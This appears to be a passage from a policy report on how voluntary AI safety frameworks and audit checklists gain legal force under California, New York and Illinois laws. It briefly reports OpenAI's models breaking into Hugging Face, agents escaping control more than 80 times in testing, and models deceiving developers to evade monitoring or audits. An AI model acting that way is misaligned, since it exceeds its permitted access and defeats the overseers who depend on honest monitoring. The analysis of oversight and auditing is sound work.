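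A clause in California's SB 53 lets federal guidance replace some of the state's rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead. From then on, failing to meet the federal standard violates SB 53, even if the federal agency wrote the document as voluntary guidance. The developer can later revoke its declaration, but it must then follow California's rules again.

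### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act much closer to SB 53.

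New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. If the office deals with the same few developers year after year, those developers may come to value its goodwill, as banks value the goodwill of their examiners. Illinois passed a third law in July 2026 that adds annual outside audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

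President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Enforcement so far

California has not announced a fine under SB 53. The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI disputed this and said it was "confident in our compliance".

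OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the "high" level for cyber risk in its framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required models at that level to have safeguards against acting contrary to their developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the model's safety report was meant to clarify it. Fortune (2026) reported that the state's justice department would not confirm or deny an investigation.

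This dispute shows how much depends on a framework's wording. If the framework had required those safeguards for "every model at the high level", OpenAI would have had a much weaker argument. It is also awkward for a company to write its own rule and later interpret an ambiguity in its own favour, though the ambiguity may have been unintentional.

California opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The California Attorney General's office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. The office sued on 16 November. The heading of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53.

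One of the main allegations is nevertheless close to what SB 53 prohibits. The state claims that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". California's unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state could also use a proven breach of SB 53 to support a claim under that law.

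SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, while the older statutes offer other remedies. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The fines it seeks are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These added remedies may be why the state chose the older statutes, although it has not said so.

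SB 53 also narrowly defines the incidents that companies must report. Most involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A hack that injured nobody counts only in limited circumstances, such as when the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring. That deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. California says it learned from OpenAI that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents.

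OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came a month after the attack, so embarrassment is a likelier cause than having been fined.

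### A skipped evaluation

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue includes this sentence in its framework: "Before we release a frontier model, ten outside biologists will spend two weeks testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon." A competitor then announces a similar model. The developer cancels the biologists' test, runs a set of automated questions instead, and releases its model on time.

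To win a case over the broken promise, the attorney general would have to prove that the company was a large frontier developer, that its framework contained the promise, and that the company didn't keep it. He would not have to show that anyone was harmed or that a customer was misled, so his case would be much easier to win than an FTC case over a missing auditor.

SB 53 also requires a transparency report by the day of release, summarising the developer's risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The report's contents affect how many violations the developer may have committed.

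| What the developer does | Legal risk | What the two sides would argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that it replaced the test | Breaking its framework | How large the fine should be |
| Reports that it followed its framework | Breaking its framework and making a false statement | Whether the person who approved the statement honestly and reasonably believed it |
| Leaves outside evaluators out of the report | Breaking its framework and publishing an incomplete report | Whether the omission makes the report inadequate |
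| Removes the promise before release | Possibly none | Whether the change took effect before the public could read it |

The last option could be a serious loophole. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could delete the promise, release the model the next day and tell the public a month later. The attorney general could argue that the published text remained binding until the company replaced it, because the law requires the company to publish the framework it follows. The company would answer that the 30-day period would mean little if a change could take effect only on publication. SB 53 does not expressly say when a change takes effect.

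The attorney general would also have to find out about the missing test. Readers might notice if the report mentioned no outside evaluators, but a false report would be harder to catch. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general, and it bars contracts that would prevent them from doing so. California has no equivalent of a bank examiner who can read any internal document on a routine visit, so it depends heavily on these employees.

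A fine alone might not have changed the developer's decision. The company earns about $77 million every two weeks. If only 5 percent of that depended on launching on time, waiting for the biologists would cost about $3.8 million, well above the maximum fine for one violation. The greater danger is a wider lawsuit in which the skipped test is evidence and a judge ends up supervising how the company tests its models.

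### Whether the law encourages vaguer promises

The developer in the example could have avoided most of this by promising "appropriate evaluations, which may include outside experts". SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it punishes them for breaking specific promises but sets no minimum number of tests or maximum level of risk. None of its ten subjects requires a company to specify when it would stop developing a model, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against volunteering such a condition.

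Other pressures discourage developers from writing vague frameworks. A large developer must address all ten subjects, including how it defines thresholds, and competitors, researchers and journalists can compare the frameworks. Many of these companies have also signed the EU's code of practice, and a vague Californian framework would not release them from the code's more specific commitments. It also would not protect a company from a claim that it had misled the public in other documents.

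Anthropic's conduct is the most useful evidence, but it is inconclusive. Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy 54 days after California's SB 53 took effect. The timing suggests a connection, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. It had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic could drop the pledge without changing any commitment the law required it to keep.

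A company can therefore reduce the legal risk of its more ambitious promises by keeping them in a second document instead of making them vaguer. This may not protect the company fully, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A false claim to have carried out a voluntary test could break that rule even if the company's compliance framework did not mention the test.

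OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that ambiguity can help a company once a law applies. But OpenAI wrote the disputed wording before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not cause it. METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks could be a baseline for a better test. If a later edition showed that fewer than eight of the same twelve companies set conditions for halting development, that would support the concern about vagueness, particularly if the companies SB 53 covers had changed more than the others.

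### Credit for following NIST's framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company with a hiring tool would make someone responsible for it, identify who it could harm, test it for bias and other faults, and decide whether to fix, restrict or withdraw it. A 2024 supplement, the Generative AI Profile, applies this approach to chatbots and similar systems. Neither document sets pass marks, and NIST does not certify companies that follow them.

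Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against them. A company has a defence if it both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework.

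Companies in Texas can also earn the defence without following NIST's framework, if they discover the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or state agency guidelines. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. A developer with a good red team would therefore lose little by ignoring NIST's profile.

Colorado's AI Act, as signed in 2024, gave companies a stronger reason to follow NIST's framework. It covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Latham & Watkins contrast this with SB 53, which concentrates on frontier models. A company had a defence if it had found and corrected a violation and also complied with that framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised or state-approved framework. Red-teaming alone was not enough. Colorado postponed the act from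 February to June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it, so the 2024 text may not reflect current law.

A safe harbour like Colorado's leaves the framework optional in law, since no official can fine a company merely for not following it. But suppose two companies discover and correct the same violation under Colorado's 2024 text. One followed NIST's framework and can use the defence. The other has a homemade system that works just as well, but it can use the defence only if a court accepts that system as a recognised framework, which it almost certainly is not. The second company could therefore lose a case that the first would win, and its lawyers and insurers will probably recommend NIST's framework next time, even if it adds nothing to safety.

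Safe harbours of this kind also give some power to whoever revises the document. Texas refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so a federal edit can change what a company has to show in a Texas court without a vote by the state legislature. NIST's documents are also difficult to use as a legal test because they describe how to organise work on risk, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether a company "substantially complies".

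### Negligence suits

A voluntary document can also affect a lawsuit even if no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, the person suing usually has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. American courts often let juries consider an industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. If most developers run a test and one does not, the jury may treat the omission as evidence of carelessness.

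Compliance usually doesn't rule out liability, because a whole industry can be careless. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable, because radios were cheap and would have prevented the loss. Similarly, an AI developer could follow every item in NIST's guidance and still be held liable if it ignored an inexpensive precaution against a danger it knew about.

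A company's own framework is more complicated as evidence because many courts let a jury see that a company broke its internal rules but do not treat those rules as the legal standard of care. Otherwise, a company that promised unusually thorough testing could be liable for omitting a test that a less ambitious competitor was free to skip. This gives careful companies some protection, but a jury may still hold a broken promise against them.

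Complying with SB 53 does not shield a developer from other laws, because its duties add to theirs. The legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". People suing under other laws can use the frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires developers to publish, even though they cannot sue for a breach of SB 53 itself.

Several lawsuits could test these principles. Two of the ten counts in Florida's case against OpenAI are negligence claims, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In a private case, the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "compressed months of safety testing into a single week" before releasing GPT-4o. If that is true, a court could compare the testing with OpenAI's own plans and with other developers' practice. But the plaintiff would still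 need to show that proper testing would have prevented the harm. No American court appears to have decided an AI case based on NIST's framework or a developer's safety framework.

### Purchasing requirements

Buyers can make a voluntary document compulsory without waiting for a court. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies buying large language models to obtain certain documents, including the kind of information developers publish in model cards, which describe a model and its limits. A developer that will not provide them risks losing the sale. The National Law Review predicts that the Illinois law will change supplier contracts and the checks companies make before buying AI, though it directly covers only a handful of developers. A hospital's contract could, for example, require a supplier to follow the supplier's own published safety framework and give notice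 of any change. If the supplier then skipped a promised test, the hospital could sue for breach of contract, although only the attorney general could enforce SB 53 itself.

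## Audit checklists and the auditors who use them

A hospital that buys a model cannot easily check whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised. An outside auditor could, but would need criteria for judging the developer. The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but the accord sets no criteria for them. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 and tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming a document. Researchers, evaluators and the developers themselves have written documents that could supply the criteria.

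### The audit card

An audit card is a structured account of how someone carried out an evaluation. It can stand alone or form part of a model card. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues proposed the format in *Audit Cards* (2025) after reviewing 25 earlier works and interviewing ten experts. Evaluators who use it report six kinds of context, justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limits of their work.

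| Context | What the evaluator reports | Average score of 20 published reports (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Expertise and background of the evaluators | 0.75 |
| What | The system tested, the purpose, and what would make the result obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and how the test relates to the danger it is meant to measure | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | How deeply the evaluators could examine the model, with or without safeguards, and their time, computing power and money | 0.35 |
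| Integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |

Staufer and colleagues produced these scores by reading 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025. For each subject, a report got two points for full information, one for minimal information and zero if it left the subject out. Seven reports gave some information about access and three about integrity, but none got full marks for either. No report explained what would make its findings obsolete.

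Some of the low scores arose because developers wrote 13 of the 20 reports about their own models, and a developer testing its own model has no outside auditor to describe. The other seven reports came from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, and the British and American government institutes), and all seven scored zero for integrity. The three reports that scored above zero were developers' papers, which mostly described contracts with people hired as a human comparison group. Readers of the outside evaluations from this period would therefore have learned almost nothing about who chose or paid the evaluators.

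The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report that nobody reviewed still gets full marks for review if it discloses this and explains why.

Official documents did little to encourage better reporting. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, norms and company policies, of which eight called for disclosure about integrity and only two about access. Their interviewees said people mostly judge evaluators informally, by reputation and past work.

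### The AI Assurance Levels

An audit card records what an auditor was able to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to define how much confidence that access justifies.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
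| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, records and decisions | Deception that compromised the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

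The levels are meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a whole company from an accurate assessment of one part. An auditor might thoroughly test the public chatbot and never learn of an internal model with fewer safeguards. The company might relax a filter the week after the audit. Or the chatbot might be well protected while the model weights are easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any filter.

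At level 1 an auditor largely takes the company's word for what it has done. The auditor could soundly conclude, for example, that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and ask staff how they really make release decisions, and so could catch a company that had published only its favourable results. Level 4 is designed for situations where the auditor must assume the company is cheating, such as an arms-control agreement.

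Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be practical by mid-year, while levels 3 and 4 still needed technical research. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

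Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain work if audits became normal. This is a reason to be cautious about the recommendation to audit every frontier developer. It matters less for the levels, because the paper states openly how little a cheap audit can show, and even acknowledges that level 1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

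### Other candidates

Outside evaluators have also formed an association, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding Brundage and colleagues list among promising recent developments. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. An evaluator who is alone in insisting on good terms risks losing the work to a less demanding competitor. A minimum shared by many evaluators makes this less likely, but it would not help much if a developer could still find a competent evaluator outside the group.

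The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes its members' practices in the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The report recommends rigorous and secure outside assessments "where appropriate" to complement the work of internal teams. Auditors might also draw on the guidance for third-party evaluators that the international network of AI institutes completed in July 2026.

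These documents differ enough that an auditor and a developer could disagree about access and both claim to be following best practice. An auditor who wants to test a model without its safeguards could cite Brundage and colleagues. A developer that thinks the request is excessive could cite its own association and argue that such access isn't appropriate in this case.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. It uses the same thresholds for large developers as California's SB 53 and requires a framework covering the same ten subjects. California and New York ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a self-described commitment, not an audit mandate. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise treats the compulsory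 audit as the feature that sets Illinois apart.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the Act on frameworks, which includes following its own framework. The company under audit therefore writes many of the criteria. The auditor can verify a specific commitment, such as two weeks of testing by outside biologists, but has much less to check if the company commits only to "appropriate evaluations".

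The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the accounting profession's rules on evidence, independence and reporting. Those rules can help an auditor decide how many records to sample, but not whether a developer's test for biological weapons was any good. For that, the auditor has to look to "best practices", which the Act doesn't define. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves roughly a year and a half to develop the auditing expertise the law requires.

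The Act's test for auditors is fairly loose. They need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in a few such experts. An auditor and the company it audits cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

Much of what the auditor must report matches the audit card. The report has to list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and the nature of the information they reviewed, and it has to assess the company's internal controls. If these rules had applied to the seven outside evaluations that scored zero for integrity, their writers would have had to disclose at least some of what they left out. Financial auditors have long disclosed similar things, so the resemblance does not show that legislators copied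 the card.

A bad finding carries no automatic penalty. The auditor describes whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviation and may recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The penalty clause in the Senate-passed version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, covers developers that have no audit or break their own framework, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not mention developers that get a poor report. But if an audit finds that a company broke its framework, the attorney general gets a written account of the violation, signed by the lead auditor. California's attorney general has to rely on whistleblowers and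 his own investigations for such evidence.

The maximum penalty for skipping one audit is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost. Neither sum is large for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The more effective deterrent is probably that a missing audit is easy to prove and would draw attention to the company's other promises.

Like California, Illinois lets developers follow designated federal guidance in place of state rules, but the guidance must also require equivalent independent audits.

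### California's approach

Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. Both regulate auditors without requiring developers to be audited. One of them, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems and models. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. California's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for these organisations, including appropriate expertise.

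An earlier version of the bill would have gone further on audit criteria. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and a more demanding one based on emerging best practice. If the commission had held hearings on its drafts, developers and critics could have argued about the criteria before auditors began using them.

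AB 1405 is less voluntary, at least for auditors. It requires the same agency to set up a registry and imposes registration requirements on anyone who offers or conducts AI audits, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A developer in California can still decline an audit without breaking either law, but an auditor whose business depends on registration has much less freedom to ignore the state's standards.

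### How one checklist item could gain force

The auditor's level of access is a good item to track because few published reports include it. Suppose an evaluation group adopts the audit card and its next report includes the line "Access: queries only, with safeguards on, for three weeks." No law required the group to write this, and the developer loses at most some credit for thoroughness.

The group then puts the item in its standard contract. Any developer that hires the group must provide a version of the model without safeguards and let the group publish a description of the access it received. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually negotiate each evaluation separately and keep the terms confidential, so a standard clause would change current practice. A developer that dislikes the clause can still hire another auditor.

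In 2028 the same group audits a developer under the Illinois law. The developer has promised in its framework to test every model with the safeguards removed, and the auditor asks for such a version to repeat a few of the tests. The developer refuses, but offers to let the auditor read its test records at the developer's offices. The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", but doesn't settle whether that includes the model. The auditor would argue that the company's own records can't confirm its claims. The developer would answer that the audit concerns whether it ran the tests, which the records show, and that a running model is not "material".

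If the developer still refuses, the auditor might write, "We read the records but could not confirm the results, because the company did not provide the model." The Act requires the auditor to describe the information it reviewed, so it would be hard to leave the limitation out. Brundage and colleagues go further, recommending that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards allow. The developer now has to publish a report that casts doubt on its safety testing, and the attorney general gets a copy.

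By this stage, an item in a voluntary template has burdened a company, although the Act doesn't specify how deeply an auditor may examine a model. But the developer could replace the auditor the following year, so the item would be binding in practice only if the next auditor was likely to insist on it too.

### Why auditors may converge

Auditors have their own reasons to treat a checklist as compulsory. In Illinois, the lead auditor has to sign the report. If the model later contributed to a disaster, investors or victims might sue the auditor, and the court would ask what a careful auditor would have done. The auditor could answer by showing that they had completed every item on a well-known checklist. If they had skipped half the items to investigate something more worrying, they would have to defend that judgement to people who already knew about the disaster.

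Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. This protection would encourage more organisations to conduct audits. But auditors would risk losing it if they departed from whatever document came to count as best practice, even if that document remained voluntary for everyone else.

Clients want audit results they can compare. An insurer setting premiums for two companies that use different models cannot easily compare them if their audits measured different things. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models, and cite an underwriting standard that the AI Underwriting Company has proposed. Once an insurer or a government buyer asks for "a level 2 audit", an auditor who uses a different method has to explain why that method is equivalent.

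Auditors will probably also copy one another. From 2028 every auditor will be able to read its competitors' redacted Illinois reports, and a new firm is likely to start from the most respected one. DLA Piper (2026) already describes the state laws as an "emerging de facto national standard" for developers' transparency. The same few developers operate in all three states, so a report format designed for Illinois could easily become the one they use elsewhere. These predictions are based on how other professions behave, since nobody has yet carried out an Illinois audit.

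### What the developer still controls

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can want to please a client even without such a fee. Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditors who failed in the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals relied on a few large clients for most of their revenue. Specialised AI auditors may be in a worse position because there are so few large frontier developers to audit, and an auditor that loses one may lose a large share of its income. The Illinois Act does not specify whether such dependence counts as a "financial interest".

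Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before staff move between developers and auditors, standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and, from level 3, payment by someone other than the company. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Without such a body, auditors have more reason to avoid angering clients than to avoid writing careless reports.

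The developer also controls much of what the auditor sees. In Illinois it can make auditors work at its offices, forbid them to copy documents and restrict their notes. It can then redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it has to describe and justify the redactions. These precautions are reasonable for a company whose model weights are worth stealing, but they make it harder for the auditor to check a detail later and for a reader to judge whether the auditor examined the right things.

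### New York City's ignored audits

A law can require an audit and specify the calculation but still have little effect. New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races.

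In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered, and one with no covered tool has nothing to publish. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for acceptable differences between groups. One possible reason is that employers with worse results decided that the law did not apply to them.

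The official review was more critical of the enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, probably because rejected applicants seldom know that an automated tool was involved.

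Unlike most voluntary guidance, Local Law 144 was a statute with a compulsory audit, an exact measure and fines. It still seems to have influenced employers less than bank guidance influenced banks, because employers had little reason to expect an inspection.

Illinois avoids the worst of this problem. Its thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, which makes it harder for a developer to decide that it isn't covered, and only a handful of companies will exceed them. The bill as the Senate passed it also requires the emergency management agency to publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statements. Anyone could compare that list with the published audits. New York's experience is a better guide to what might happen if a state extended compulsory audits to the thousands of businesses that use AI.

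### Evaluators who stay

Annual audits also suit frontier AI poorly because developers release several models a year and adjust them constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, releases and incidents as they happen, and the fastest changes through automatic monitoring.

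Evaluators working inside a developer could do much of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded third-party evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator might notice that a team had cancelled a test before the model went on sale, whereas an Illinois auditor might discover it most of a year later.

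Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also come to see problems as the staff do. Because these are pledges, the companies can change them, as Anthropic changed its pledge to pause. The pledges' value depends on contract terms such as whether the evaluators can publish without permission and whether the company can remove them after a critical finding.

A November 2026 Senate proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, calls for resident examiners, which the largest banks already have. If a developer could refuse an examiner without consequence, the examiner would be in much the same position as an embedded evaluator.

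### Paperwork and comparison

Critics of checklists worry that companies will learn to produce the documents instead of making their models safer. Brundage and colleagues are proposing a standard themselves, but they also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They observe that financial auditors who concentrate on procedure can miss problems that affect a whole company. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems, look for unexpected weaknesses and combine several small ones into a serious attack. A fixed list would rarely reveal such an attack.

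The Illinois audit is exposed to this problem because it tests compliance with the developer's own framework. A company with a vague framework and excellent records could get a better report than one that promised ambitious tests and missed one of them. *Purpose of Evaluation*, a document from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, cites comments in which the security company Trail of Bits argued that auditors should assess a system against verifiable claims instead of accepted benchmarks. That approach gives auditors something concrete to check, but it lets the company decide what to claim. The accounting firm PwC preferred to have management declare compliance with a standard and an outsider confirm the declaration. This makes companies easier to compare if the standard is good.

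There is still a strong case for some kind of checklist, because without one readers cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. Staufer and colleagues found large differences even within one company. Four Google DeepMind documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 out of 2 for the context they gave. Two auditors could both report "no evidence of dangerous cyber capability", one after three weeks of queries and the other after months of access to the model's internals with its safeguards removed. A reader who sees only that conclusion will give both reports the same weight.

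Much of the disagreement goes away if the checklist covers what auditors disclose and leaves them free to choose their tests. Auditors who had to state who paid, how long the work took and what the company refused to show could still pursue an unexpected problem. A rule that they ask every model the same 500 questions would prevent that, and developers could train their models to answer them. The audit card is mostly a checklist of disclosures. The assurance levels also leave the choice of tests largely open, but they tie each level to a certain depth of access, so a buyer who insisted on a level would in effect specify part of the method.

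Disclosure would require small evaluation groups to spend time on reports instead of testing, and it helps only if someone reads the reports. Staufer and colleagues' interviewees said that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level and that other evaluators use them more. An insurer setting a price, or an attorney general looking for a broken promise, would have a stronger reason to read the line about access.

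## Procedural safeguards for guidance that binds in practice

A developer that disagrees with an audit checklist, or with the official applying it, needs a way to object. The FDA adopted procedures for this in 1997, and Congress wrote parts of them into law the same year. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007) extended many of the same ideas to most of the executive branch. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, made recommendations in 1992 and again in 2017, when it drew on Parrillo's interviews.

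### Safeguards in writing a document

Under the 2007 bulletin, each agency lists its significant guidance on its website so that companies can plan for it. The agency adds new documents within 30 days and marks those it has changed or withdrawn in the past year. Each document must cite the statute or regulation it interprets, so readers can check whether the advice goes further than the law. A stricter Department of Defense rule automatically rescinds any guidance missing from the department's public website. Publication does little harm unless the document contains test questions or describes a weakness that an attacker could use.

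Public comment can catch mistakes that officials would miss. The bulletin requires it only for "economically significant" guidance, such as a document that could reasonably be expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. For such guidance, the agency publishes a draft, takes comments and posts a response. The Office of Management and Budget accepted that voluntary advice can have effects this large. In its example, an agency offers a fast track to companies that do a particular thing and sends everyone else through a slow application with an uncertain result. Public comment also delays guidance. Even with a 30-day comment period, the process can take months because officials have to read and answer the comments.

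The bulletin has no rule on conflicts of interest, presumably because most agency guidance is written by civil servants, who are subject to federal ethics laws. But Meta's chief executive drafted the White House accord, Chinese developers helped write the standard for assessing their own products, and auditors depend on developers' fees. Rules could require drafters to disclose who pays them and stay out of decisions that affect their employers, and could require auditors to wait before taking a job with a client. Strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they work for a developer or have a contract with one. Disclosure alone is weaker but would keep those people involved.

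Review dates help because guidance often outlasts the facts behind it. The 2011 guidance on banks' models stayed in place for 15 years. The FDA's regulation requires periodic reviews of guidance but sets no interval. At the Defense Department, anyone can ask for a guidance document to be changed or withdrawn, and the office responsible should answer within 90 days. An expiry date is stronger than a review date because the guidance lapses unless officials renew it. But renewal takes staff away from other work, and as the date approaches, companies don't know which version to prepare for.

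### Safeguards in applying it

The bulletin includes a model disclaimer telling companies that they "can use an alternative approach" if it satisfies the law. It also bans words such as "shall" and "must" unless the agency is describing a legal duty or instructing its own staff. But it bars employees from departing from significant guidance without a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. This makes treatment more consistent, but an examiner then needs permission to accept an alternative and not to refuse one. In 2017 the Administrative Conference suggested that an office used to working cooperatively with companies handle requests to use alternatives. That office would still need experts who could judge them.

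If an agency explains in writing why it rejected a company's proposed alternative, the company can correct the proposal instead of guessing what was wrong with it. When an agency accepts an alternative that others could use, the Conference recommends publishing the decision and the reasons for it. But an overworked official may refuse an alternative just to avoid explaining an approval.

An appeal is most useful if the person who hears it has no stake in the first decision. The Conference therefore suggested that appeals go to a senior official who is not the direct superior of the staff who refused. Similarly, Congress has required American bank regulators since 1994 to let banks appeal to an official who does not report to the person who made the decision. Appeals take up senior officials' time, and companies may not use them for fear of annoying their regular reviewers. Complaints through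 a trade association or an ombudsman could reduce that fear by keeping the company's name out of the dispute.

Training is meant for examiners who don't distinguish recommendations from rules. The Office of Management and Budget wanted agencies to train everyone who writes or applies significant guidance. The Conference added that staff should know that approving a lawful alternative will not hurt their careers. Training costs little, but it can't give examiners more time or authority.

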